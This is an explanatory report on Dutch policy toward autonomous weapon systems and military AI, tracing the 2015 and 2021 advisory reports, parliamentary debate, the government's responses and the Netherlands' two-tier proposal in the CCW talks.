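# Dutch policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

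## What was Dutch policy before 2021, and who shaped it?

The Netherlands seeks international limits on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It also wants to equip its own armed forces with artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2023 it hosted REAIM, the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. Two independent bodies that advise the Dutch government and parliament did much of the preparatory work for this policy. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV in Dutch) covers foreign and defence policy, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) covers international law.

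International humanitarian law applies to every weapon used in armed conflict, and three of its rules come up repeatedly in debates about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether international law permits a new weapon. In the Netherlands, a committee of military personnel and defence officials carries out this review and advises the minister of defence.

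States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Much of the discussion concerns "meaningful human control", a term states have never agreed how to define. It refers to control by people who understand the weapon and its setting well enough to make lawful decisions about its use.

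### The advisers' report of 2015

In November 2013 the government told parliament that the Dutch armed forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. Earlier that year Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots", and the Dutch peace organisation PAX had helped found the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In April 2015 the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, and the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, asked the AIV and the CAVV for advice, including on Heyns's proposed moratorium. A joint committee led by Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general, prepared the advice. The experts it consulted included Miriam Struyk of PAX, who criticised the result soon afterwards.

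In AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) the advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one that, without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria. A human has decided to deploy it, knowing that an attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". That last condition matters a good deal. It excludes two systems that the Dutch forces already had, the Goalkeeper gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the Patriot air-defence missile, because operators supervise both and can switch them off. (The advisers admitted that these operators may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot.)

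They sorted weapons by the place of the human in relation to the "loop", the process of deciding which targets to select and attack.

| Place of the human | What people do | Example | The advisers' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Select the target or type of target, which the weapon then attacks | Tomahawk cruise missile | Not an autonomous weapon |
| On the loop | Supervise a weapon that picks individual targets, and intervene if necessary | Goalkeeper, Patriot | Not an autonomous weapon |
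| Out of the loop | Set the target type, area and duration beforehand, with no means of stopping the attack | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | Autonomous weapon |
| Beyond the wider loop | Nothing: the weapon sets its own objective, time and place | None exists | Fully autonomous weapon |

The rest of the advice depended on the "wider loop" in the last row. Most writers used "loop" to mean selecting and attacking a target. AIV/CAVV called this the narrow loop and defined a wider one that covers NATO's whole targeting process. That process has six steps: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, matching weapons to targets, the commander's decision, planning and executing the mission, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon goes into action in the fifth step, after people have chosen the type of target and the weapon and estimated the harm to civilians. The advisers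 placed human control in the steps before and after the weapon is used, which leaves it free to select and attack targets on its own in between.

They attached conditions to this. People must decide consciously and with enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, the weapon must be tested realistically, and its users must be well trained. The advisers did not count pressing a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, as meaningful control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, also wanted to require live awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. The advisers declined, replying that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target since the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to abort an attack.

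They also thought that people, not machines, would have to make the legal judgements on distinction, proportionality and precaution for at least ten years. They expected no weapon in the foreseeable future to be able to distinguish a civilian taking part in hostilities from one firing into the air at a wedding. A commander therefore has to settle such questions in advance, and may deploy the weapon only when it is almost certain that no violation will follow. That will often be possible on the high seas or in thinly populated areas, but in a town, a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus.

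Human Rights Watch had argued in April 2015 that nobody could be held responsible for the unlawful acts of such weapons. AIV/CAVV answered that accountability moves from the soldier who picks a target to the commander who deploys the weapon and the person who activates it. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of a war crime is liable for it, and using the weapon in a situation it was not designed for could meet that test. The argument is weaker internationally because, by the advisers' own account, the prevailing reading of the International Criminal Court's statute excludes recklessness of this kind, which would leave a gap at that court. They still concluded that there was no accountability gap as long as humans decide whether to deploy the weapon.

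The advisers gave two kinds of reason against a moratorium. One was that it would serve no purpose yet. Autonomous weapons as a class do not fall under the existing prohibitions, which cover weapons that cannot distinguish between military and civilian targets, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that nobody can control. States could therefore judge each weapon separately in an Article 36 review. The advisers also expected people to remain in the wider loop for at least a decade, and probably for several. They thought fully autonomous weapons were unlikely in that time and could not see why a state would want one.

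The advisers' other objection was practical. Most of the technology is civilian software, which inspectors cannot trace as they trace plutonium or uranium. States had not agreed on definitions ("a moratorium on what?"), and only five had supported a moratorium or ban in Geneva that April: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The inspection problem is serious. The other two points are weaker, since support is low partly because governments wait for one another, and the advisers wrote their own definition despite the lack of an agreed one. Instead of a ban, they recommended a guide to existing law under the CCW, wider and more open use of Article 36 reviews, and a review of their advice after five years.

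### The government's response and PAX's objections

The cabinet adopted nearly all of this in March 2016. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, accepted the definition and the wider loop and agreed that meaningful human control required no new rules. They saw a future role for autonomous weapons in the Dutch forces, which would also have to defend themselves against opponents using them. They rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance, arguing that these could not comply with international law, but opposed a moratorium on them as unfeasible.

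In May, the ministers argued against an additional CCW protocol in their answers to written questions from five parliamentary parties. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the lower house's record of that exchange, shows that they considered existing law sufficient wherever meaningful human control exists. Nobody had yet defined the limits of that control, and the ministers feared that starting talks from restrictions would damage the discussion needed to define them. They also thought restrictions would probably be ineffective, and would hold back civilian uses of autonomy in cars, health care and banking. The Netherlands therefore wanted a CCW expert group with a mandate to discuss but not negotiate. By the ministers' count, most of the 121 parties at the time wanted the same, while twelve states favoured restrictions.

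The Green party, GroenLinks, objected that chemicals also have civilian uses, yet states had banned chemical weapons. The ministers replied that chemical weapons involve fairly simple technology in a few industries, whereas autonomy is largely software and is used in many industries. They also corrected their statement from March that the International Committee of the Red Cross shared their view that a moratorium was unfeasible. The Dutch Red Cross had since told them that the Committee had never expressed a view on feasibility and had said only that it was not calling for a ban or a moratorium at that time.

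PAX criticised the advice in November 2015 and the government's response in April 2016. It mainly objected to the wider loop, which PAX (2015) called a loophole. PAX argued that control matters most when a weapon selects and attacks a target, and that a definition that moves control to an earlier stage allows an uncontrolled attack to pass as a controlled one. The advisers also reserved the label "fully autonomous" for machines so remote a prospect that, to PAX, they seemed to be defining the problem away.

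Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" for any weapon that leaves humans out of the narrow loop, which would include the Harpy, while the Dutch ministers used the term for a machine that runs the entire targeting process by itself. Both could therefore oppose fully autonomous weapons and mean different things. The Dutch declaration ruled out no weapon that anyone was then known to be building.

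In its April 2016 brief *Killer robots*, PAX described what can go wrong between launch and attack. An enemy tank might drive into a populated area, fleeing civilians might gather near it, or enemy troops might surrender when nobody can recall the weapon. PAX also asked who would limit the weapon's parameters, such as whether it may hunt within a street or a whole city, and for an hour or a month.

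According to the Tweede Kamer record, the ministers answered that a commander who considers the weapon unsuitable, for instance because circumstances may change, does not use it. They added that, with the technology of the time, there were very few situations in which anyone could lawfully use such a weapon. They could not give an exact boundary because every situation differs, and they did not require that a human be able to intervene after launch.

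PAX and the advisers largely agreed on the facts. The advisers had also written that human control weakens as a weapon operates for longer, over a larger area or in a more changeable environment. They disagreed about whether to trust the commander's judgement each time or to set a rule. PAX's examples do show a weakness in the advisers' position, because an attack that was lawful at launch can be unlawful by the time the weapon strikes. This is also true of an ordinary missile, but a weapon that searches an area for hours leaves far more time for circumstances to change.

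PAX also had less faith than the advisers in Article 36 reviews, because few states carry them out, few publish anything about them, and landmines and cluster munitions had passed them before states banned those weapons. The ministers conceded the last point, explaining that a review establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully but cannot guarantee that it will be. They added that the Dutch committee can attach conditions to its approval. They admitted that they lacked complete information on which countries carried out reviews, even though the advice relied on national reviews in place of a treaty.

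PAX also accused the advisers of considering only what the Netherlands might do with these weapons, and hardly what would happen if many states and armed groups had them. The advisers had mentioned proliferation mainly as a reason why controls would fail. They wrote that nobody had adequately studied whether autonomous weapons would make governments quicker to use force. PAX thought a review after five years was much too passive, and cited some 3,000 AI and robotics researchers who expected such systems to be possible within years, not decades.

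Technical progress could not settle the ethical disagreement. PAX argued that handing the decision to kill to a machine also hands over morality, and violates the dignity of the victims, of the soldiers and of the public in whose name they act. In its view, this would be wrong even if the machine obeyed humanitarian law perfectly. AIV/CAVV saw no serious ethical problem as long as a human deliberately decides to deploy the weapon, because the use of force is then intentional. The ministers agreed, but added under questioning that "not problematic" does not mean "always good".

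### Pressure for change, 2019–2021

Dutch policy changed little over the next few years, but the context changed. The parties to the CCW set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2019 a motion by the member of parliament Sven Koopmans added to the pressure at home, and the government later listed its follow-up to the motion among its efforts to make human control a firmer part of weapon reviews. In June 2020, close to the five-year mark, the government asked the AIV and the CAVV to update their advice. By 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose restraint the ministers had cited in 2016, was calling for new rules.

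Salima Belhaj, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, did not wait for the update. Belhaj (2021), in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen*, a policy paper that she submitted in May, proposed a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate the others by guaranteeing meaningful human control. She also wanted the government to:

- press other countries, above all in the EU, to write Article 36 into national law;
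- specify which steps of the targeting process a human must perform;
- refuse all Dutch, EU and NATO funding for fully autonomous weapons, and work to prevent such investment;
- require a data recorder on every autonomous weapon that the Netherlands develops or buys, an idea the advisers had raised in 2015;
- discuss the use of partially autonomous weapons with parliament before and after each military mission.

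The ministers of defence and foreign affairs, by then Ank Bijleveld and Sigrid Kaag, replied on 28 June 2021. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), they acknowledged that the Dutch position still rested largely on the 2015 advice and postponed any revision until the new advice arrived. They described three camps in Geneva. About thirty countries, including Austria and Pakistan, wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A small group including Russia wanted no further measures or talks. The ministers placed the Netherlands in a large middle group with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, which considered existing law sufficient for now but wanted more guidance on applying it. They were disappointed that states had still not agreed on what meaningful human control means, an agreement the Netherlands had been working towards for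 years.

They answered most of Belhaj's other points by saying that the Netherlands was already doing enough. They said it was urging other states to adopt weapon reviews and that its systems already recorded data, though not all systems recorded the same data. They considered a reference to international law sufficient for the European Defence Fund. They also repeated the 2016 formula for the steps reserved for humans, which was that people program the characteristics of the targets, decide on deployment and assess the effects.

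The same letter contains the other half of Dutch policy: the ministers considered it relevant to increase both knowledge of autonomous systems and their availability. Their reasons were that autonomous technology was advancing very fast among partners and potential opponents, and that the armed forces were short of personnel, wanted to expose fewer people to danger and needed more striking power.

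In August 2021 a working group at KIVI, the Dutch engineers' association, argued that Belhaj's limits on developing fully autonomous weapons would make it harder for the Netherlands to build up knowledge it needs, even when potential opponents are known to be developing such weapons. The group, which spoke for itself and not for KIVI, warned that a country that does not understand these weapons may be unable to defend itself against them. The 2015 advisers had also urged continued investment in research. But an objection to limits on research is easier to accept than an objection to limits on development. Belhaj's proposal, as the government summarised it, concerned support for developing one class of weapon, and the engineers gave no example of defensive knowledge that could be gained only by building such a weapon.

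The engineers in the working group wanted more human control than the government did in one respect. The government's definition assumed that nobody could stop an attack after launch, but the working group wanted a veto button to cancel deployment, along with careful programming of the targets. It preferred this to a separate human decision before every defensive shot, which it wrote could lead to deaths because people react too slowly.

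Parliament debated Belhaj's paper on 13 December 2021, although the defence minister had asked in a letter to postpone the debate (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The week before, the AIV and the CAVV had published updated advice in which they now favoured a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s*, Van Ginneken (2021) asked the government to argue for an additional protocol or a separate treaty on such weapons at that month's CCW review conference. In *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s*, Van Wijngaarden (2021) asked the government to take no new position until it had assessed the advice. The government presented its assessment in June 2022.

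## Why did the advisers call for a ban in 2021, and what did the government accept?

The AIV and the CAVV finished their update on 3 December 2021, in time for that month's CCW review conference. Jan Broeks, another retired lieutenant-general, chaired the joint committee, and the legal scholar Berenice Boutin of the Asser Institute wrote the paper on which the update's legal chapter was based. The advisers now wanted the government to seek a treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons. For partially autonomous weapons ("semi-autonomous" in the English text), which stay under some human control, they wanted international rules. They also urged the government to invest in partially autonomous weapons, and called this combination a two-track approach.

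### The argument for a ban

The case that AIV/CAVV made for a ban runs as follows:

1. An attack is lawful only if it meets the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Judging this means weighing military necessity against humanity in a particular situation, which takes ethical as well as legal judgement.
2. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement or possibility of intervention. No person makes the judgement, and the machine cannot make it, least of all in combat, where circumstances keep changing.
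3. Nobody can therefore use such a weapon lawfully, so existing law already prohibits it by implication.
4. States should make the prohibition explicit in a treaty, for instance a new protocol to the CCW, and it should cover both development and use.

The second step depends partly on the state of technology. The advisers wrote that machines are "not (yet)" able to apply the rules on their own, though they thought algorithms were unlikely ever to be able to. In the government's response, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence gave this step a firmer basis, saying that humanitarian law places these duties on the person who plans, authorises or carries out an attack (Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2022). On that reading, better software would not make a fully autonomous weapon lawful. But these rules are about attacks, so they support a ban on using such weapons more directly than a ban on developing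 them.

In 2015 the advisers already considered fully autonomous weapons unlawful but did not ask for a treaty. By 2021 the law had not changed, but more states and armed groups were working on weapons with AI. AIV/CAVV cited Azerbaijan's drones and self-guided munitions in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Israel's use of an AI-controlled drone swarm in Gaza, and Russia's aim of making a third of its combat power partially autonomous by 2030. They also expected private companies to set the standards if states did not. By the advisers' own classification, most of these examples concern partially autonomous weapons, so they are a better reason to regulate those than to hurry a ban on fully autonomous ones.

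The advisers still opposed a moratorium, largely for the reasons they had given in 2015, and did not explain why the same objections would not apply to a ban. One possible reason is that banning only weapons that nobody can use lawfully would restrict states less than halting a whole field, but this holds only if states can tell which weapons those are.

The international race for military technology was also AIV/CAVV's reason to invest. People have too little time to react to an incoming hypersonic missile, and AIV/CAVV considered autonomous systems generally more precise, faster and often safer. They therefore thought the Netherlands needed to have partially autonomous weapons and develop them with allies, provided that better rules governed them. The AI in these weapons had to be explainable, meaning that users can understand how it reaches its results. Better rules may be hard to agree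 on, because AIV/CAVV also thought that recent shifts in relations between states had made international agreement less likely. They did not say whether the Netherlands should forgo these weapons if no such rules were agreed.

### Which weapons are fully autonomous?

The advisers dropped their 2015 terms for weapons, "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which they felt had not helped the international debate. They replaced them with a scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey devised and Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed further.

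| Level | What the weapon does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Select the target and start the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Choose which to attack |
| 3 | Selects targets | Approve them before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervise, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets according to the goals of the mission | Set those goals beforehand, and nothing more |

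According to AIV/CAVV, only level 5 weapons lack human control, which makes them unlawful. Weapons at the other levels are partially autonomous to varying degrees and can be lawful. The Goalkeeper gun, whose operators can switch it off, fits level 4.

The radar-hunting Harpy is harder to classify. The advisers kept their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which they had illustrated with the Harpy. They also described the Harpy as a munition that detects and attacks targets by itself, which seems to fit level 5. But they listed it as partially autonomous, along with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone and the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American warship.

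They took this category from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry, which used a different test. The French committee classes a weapon as only partially autonomous if it cannot change the criteria that people have programmed into it and cannot start using lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy cannot switch to targets other than radars, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second only if launching it counts as the human intervention. The scale instead classifies weapons by whether anyone still has control over them after activation.

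The choice of test determines what the ban would cover. If the scale decides, the ban covers a munition that Azerbaijan had in its arsenal in 2020. If the French test decides, it covers mainly weapons that rewrite their own targeting rules, and the advisers named none that does. Their summary points towards the narrower reading, since it describes the unlawful weapons as ones that use machine learning to interpret rules. They were no more consistent about the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can identify and shoot intruders. In the main text it is a well-known "lethal autonomous weapon system", a term they equated with full autonomy, but in the glossary it is partially autonomous. (Hoekstra and Ollongren later pointed out that other states do not necessarily use the term for full autonomy.)

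The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids this problem by not distinguishing between full and partial autonomy. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after activation, whether or not it uses AI. This includes mines, some munitions that loiter over an area, and close-in guns like the Goalkeeper, at least in some modes. The ICRC would ban such weapons if they target people or if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. A munition that reliably attacks only radars could stay legal under strict limits.

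### Criteria for human control

According to AIV/CAVV, control is meaningful if the people who decide to use a weapon have sufficient and effective control over it, and a basic understanding of the information involved and the setting. The advisers wanted to spread this control over the weapon's whole life, from design and purchase to deployment, so that it never rests with one person. They also wanted the government to give autonomous weapons more attention in its letters to parliament about military missions.

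The advisers proposed five criteria for regulating use, drawing on work by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table shows how the criteria apply to a ship defending itself at sea and to a weapon used in a city.

| Criterion | The advisers' view | Ship's defence against missiles | Weapon used in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Far-reaching autonomy may be acceptable against projectiles, less readily against people | Incoming missiles | People, vehicles or buildings, which may resemble civilian ones |
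| Duration | Longer use is less predictable | Very short for each attack, though the system may stay on | Possibly hours, if the weapon has to search |
| Area | Small, with clearly defined targets | Airspace around the ship | Streets through which people and vehicles keep moving |
| Circumstances | Less autonomy near civilians, more where they stay out or the enemy cannot interfere | Often no civilians nearby | Many civilians, with fighters among them |
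| Human–machine interaction | Users understand the effects, watch from a distance and can intervene; the weapon switches off if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area | The crew supervise, but may react too slowly | Operators need a live view and a means of stopping the attack, which the enemy may disrupt |

The ship's defence meets the criteria fairly easily, although the crew's supervision is its weak point. The crew has to exercise most of its control earlier, when it checks that no friendly or civilian aircraft is near and switches the system on. In the city, every criterion favours less autonomy. AIV/CAVV did not rule out partially autonomous weapons there, and one that only proposes targets for a person to approve might be acceptable.

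The criteria contain no thresholds, so a commander cannot tell from them how many hours, streets or civilians are too many. The advisers also left open whether a person must approve each attack or only be able to block it. This is a large omission because a person may have little chance to block a fast attack.

The criterion on human–machine interaction is stricter than the 2015 advice, which required neither a live view nor a means of aborting the attack. It also conflicts with the definition the advisers kept, under which nobody can stop an attack after launch, so every weapon that fits the definition fails the criterion. Elsewhere in the report, the advisers stayed closer to their old position, writing that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control. PAX had objected to that view in 2015.

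### The disagreement with the Red Cross

The advisers adopted much of the ICRC's thinking on control but not its call to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its position of May 2021, the ICRC based this call on ethics and on the need to protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight, such as the wounded and those who surrender. AIV/CAVV would allow partially autonomous weapons to attack combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, if the weapons were under meaningful human control. They argued that in some scenarios the risk to the civilian population would be minimal. (Outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets stricter limits, they wanted lethal force to remain under human control at all times.)

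Their argument addresses only part of the ICRC's objection, because a soldier can also surrender in an empty desert. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC added that a person's legal status can change between activation and attack, and that no programmed profile can cover the endless variety of human behaviour in war. For example, AIV/CAVV described the SGR-A1 gun as able to recognise surrender when an intruder drops a weapon and raises both hands, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to do either.

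The ICRC's ban would not apply to a weapon if a person approves each target, because its definition does not count such a weapon as autonomous. The advisers and the ICRC therefore disagree mainly over weapons that select and attack people on their own while someone supervises. The advisers' position on these weapons depends on the supervisor noticing a surrender in time, and they gave no evidence that supervisors would.

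### Strict liability for states

In 2015 the advisers saw no accountability gap, but in 2021 they conceded that possibly nobody would be legally liable for harm an autonomous weapon causes, because everyone involved had done their own task properly. International criminal law generally holds people liable only if they intended the harm or knowingly risked it. Operators and commanders are therefore not liable for a malfunction they could not foresee, and developers are usually too far from the battlefield for a court to blame them.

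AIV/CAVV suggested closing this gap with strict liability for states. A state would have to pay for damage caused by technical defects or design flaws even if it had taken every precaution and broken no rule, as some space treaties already require. States can compensate victims more easily than individuals can, and having to pay would encourage them to demand better weapons.

This would require a new treaty, and it would not cover harm from an attack that complied with humanitarian law. When civilians die, their families may therefore have to show that the weapon malfunctioned, although the armed forces that used it are likely to hold most of the evidence. The data recorder that Belhaj wanted on every autonomous weapon would help the families if they had access to its data.

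### The government's response

The ministers sent their response to parliament on 17 June 2022 and presented it as the new basis of Dutch policy. Hoekstra and Ollongren divided the states in the debate into four groups:

- states that consider existing law adequate and want no further measures;
- states that want to clarify existing law but are not, or not yet, willing to support a ban or new obligations;
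- states that want a ban, for example on fully autonomous weapons, and obligations for the weapons that remain legal;
- states that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and impose far-reaching obligations on the rest.

They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted only to clarify the law. They did not say which group it had now joined, but their answers matched the position of the states that want a ban on fully autonomous weapons and obligations for other autonomous weapons.

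| Answer | Recommendation | The ministers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Follow developments more closely (1) | The armed forces already fund research and experiments |
| Accepted | Promote common standards within NATO (7) | The Netherlands will press harder for them |
| Accepted | Require explainable AI (8) | The defence organisation is developing standards for documenting and auditing algorithms |
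| Accepted | Make agreements with companies and scientists (9) | Joint work is under way |
| Accepted | Update the advice (10) | At a later milestone, with no date |
| Accepted with qualifications | Seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons (2) | Several conditions, discussed below |
| Accepted with qualifications | Help develop rules for partially autonomous weapons, based on meaningful human control (3 and 5) | No definition of that control for now |
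| Largely accepted | Develop weapons with allies, and control exports and investment (6) | The Netherlands should not depend completely on another power, even an ally |
| Partly accepted | Urge states to put Article 36 reviews into national law and publish them (4) | States should choose how to meet the duty, and full publication could harm security and business interests |

Strict liability was not one of the ten recommendations. The ministers noted that existing law in this area did not include it, and they promised to explore the options with the help of a SIPRI study that the Netherlands was partly funding.

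The ministers accepted the ban "in full", but their conditions could limit it considerably. They required a definition that was not so broad that it included the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which they considered vital to national security, nor so narrow that the ban had no practical effect. Both systems are easy to exclude on the advisers' scale because operators supervise them. However, the ministers named no weapon that the ban should cover, and did not mention the Harpy.

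The ministers also wanted the states that develop autonomous weapons to join. The official English translation refers to "all states" active in this field, while the Dutch text that the Dutch government (2022) sent to parliament has only "the states". The ministers called these states' participation important for a feasible and effective ban, rather than a strict precondition. It would still be hard to achieve, because by the ministers' own account many parties to the CCW, including major military powers, had little interest in moving the talks to another forum. States had gone outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The ministers doubted that this would work for autonomous weapons without the major powers, so they stayed with a forum in which any of those powers can block a treaty.

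The ministers also said the armed forces must remain free to study, with allies, fully autonomous weapons that potential opponents might use, even if those weapons were illegal. This met the KIVI engineers' concern about defensive knowledge, and it narrowed the advisers' proposed ban, which covered development. The ministers did not say where research ends and development begins, and building a prototype to test a defence could count as either.

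The ministers said they had not defined meaningful human control because states disagreed even on whether to use the term, and because choosing one definition would oversimplify the debate. They also argued that how much control is needed depends on the situation, since stopping a missile over the open sea requires less control than a chaotic fight in a densely populated area.

The second reason shows only that no single degree of control suits every case. A definition could still list what commanders must consider, and the ministers moved partly towards one when they called the advisers' five criteria a good basis for regulation. But the advisers had used meaningful human control to separate lawful weapons from unlawful ones, so without a definition of it the ministers needed another test. They chose the preservation of human judgement, with human control as the means of preserving it. They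 concluded that states should explicitly prohibit weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law.

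## What would the Netherlands prohibit, and what would it regulate?

After 2022 the government developed the ministers' conclusion into what Dutch diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with international law, and regulate all the others so that people keep judgement and control over them. (It is not the same as the advisers' "two-track approach" of 2021.)

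The advisers had proposed prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, whereas the two-tier approach prohibits weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The government therefore no longer has to decide whether a munition like the Harpy is fully or partially autonomous, but it does have to decide whether anyone can use the Harpy lawfully, which may be no easier.

### The proposal of 2023 and 2024

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, presented the approach to the Group of Governmental Experts on 15 May 2023 (In den Bosch, 2023, *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*). He saw "broad consensus emerging" on it and said that the Netherlands supported a legally binding document. He acknowledged that some parties to the CCW were perhaps not ready for one, and asked the delegations that wanted more to support whatever progress the group could make that year.

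The Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*, which the government sent to the UN in April 2024, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and apply force against a target without further human intervention". A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator is watching it and can switch it off. The advisers' definition was narrower, covering only weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

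A weapon also counts if it needs human input after activation but that input is "merely nominal". Without this rule, a state could take a weapon out of the definition by adding a button for someone to press. The submission does not define nominal input. The advisers' 2015 example of a person who presses a button whenever it lights up presumably qualifies. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each target on a screen is a harder case.

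The government proposed that a new treaty, preferably a protocol to the CCW, should spell out which weapons it prohibits. It suggested three categories:

- weapons designed for use against civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- weapons whose design prevents people from reasonably predicting and controlling their effects in the circumstances of use.

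The third category could include weapons that can change their own task, goal or rules of engagement without human approval. The Netherlands considers such weapons inherently unpredictable and outside any responsible chain of command, yet it says only that a prohibition could cover them. This is oddly cautious, since an inherently unpredictable weapon would seem to belong in this category by definition.

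For all other autonomous weapons, the submission lists measures that states could take:

- limit the types and number of targets, and the time and area in which the weapon operates;
- keep people aware of the situation in that area;
- give operators an intuitive interface;
- test and evaluate the weapon extensively;
- review its legality;
- train everyone who works with it.

According to the submission, no single set of measures suits every weapon, because the choice depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its users. Most of the list follows the advisers' five criteria, but it omits their requirement that users be able to intervene during an attack. The submission calls for a binding instrument only in connection with the prohibitions and does not specify whether the measures would also be binding.

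### Three weapons sorted

Dutch documents settle only part of how the approach would apply to particular weapons.

| Weapon | Autonomous under the 2024 definition? | Tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Yes, when it fires without an operator's approval | Regulated | The ministers' 2022 letter keeps it out of the ban; the rest is inference |
| A munition that searches an area for radars, like the Harpy | Yes | Regulated if users can predict and control its effects, otherwise prohibited | Inference |
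| A weapon that can change its own mission without approval | Yes | Possibly prohibited | The Netherlands' 2024 submission |

The Goalkeeper gun fits easily within the proposed rules. The submission defines autonomous weapons broadly but would ban a much narrower group, which leaves room for the exception the ministers made in 2022. Limits on targets and area are also largely built into the gun.

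The third category is ambiguous for the searching munition because it refers both to a weapon's design and to the circumstances of its use. The munition's effects are fairly predictable if a commander sends it over open sea, where the only radars are on enemy warships, but if it spends hours near a coastal city, it might find the radar of a civilian airport. If the category depends on design, the treaty has to allow or prohibit the munition everywhere, whereas if it depends on circumstances, the treaty restricts how commanders use the munition without banning it.

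For the third weapon, it is unclear what counts as a change of mission. A drone that flies around a storm has not changed its mission, but a drone sent to find radars has if it attacks a truck instead. A drone that was sent after one radar and picks another when the first is switched off is a less clear case. The category also depends on what a weapon can do, and a software update can add or remove an ability. Inspectors would struggle to trace such an update.

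### Does the ban add anything to existing law?

A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully appears to ban nothing new, and the advisers had made the same point about fully autonomous weapons. States that do not want new rules can accept such a ban without changing anything. Türkiye did roughly this on 4 September 2026, when the expert group was about to adopt its final report. According to the transcript in the United Nations archive, the Turkish delegate agreed to the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and that "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

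The Netherlands replies that existing rules need to be made more specific. Its submission argues that people exercise less judgement over force when they use autonomous weapons, which makes the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution harder to apply. It adds that states will comply more easily if they spell out what the rules require. The Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2025, goes slightly further and asks for clear measures "where the current legal framework does not suffice", partly so that industry knows what it may build.

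This reply is weak for the first two categories, which repeat existing prohibitions in almost the same words. The third category also overlaps with existing law, but the example of a weapon that changes its own mission adds a test that reviewers could apply to a design before anyone has used the weapon. Under the general rule, they would have to argue about what the weapon might do in battle.

The Dutch proposal would add to existing law in two other ways. It covers design and development, whereas most humanitarian law concerns the conduct of attacks. A new protocol could also bind states that never joined Additional Protocol I, which establishes the duty to review new weapons. Türkiye is one of them, and its delegate said it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

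The measures for lawful weapons were not new either. The expert group had already concluded in May 2023 that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of operations and train personnel adequately, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The Dutch list would have more effect if a treaty made such measures compulsory.

### Weapons that target people

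None of the three Dutch categories covers a weapon designed to attack enemy soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the group's draft so that it would do more than restate humanitarian law. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people.

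The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would exclude objects that are lawful targets only while soldiers are using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow, which may be back in ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes.

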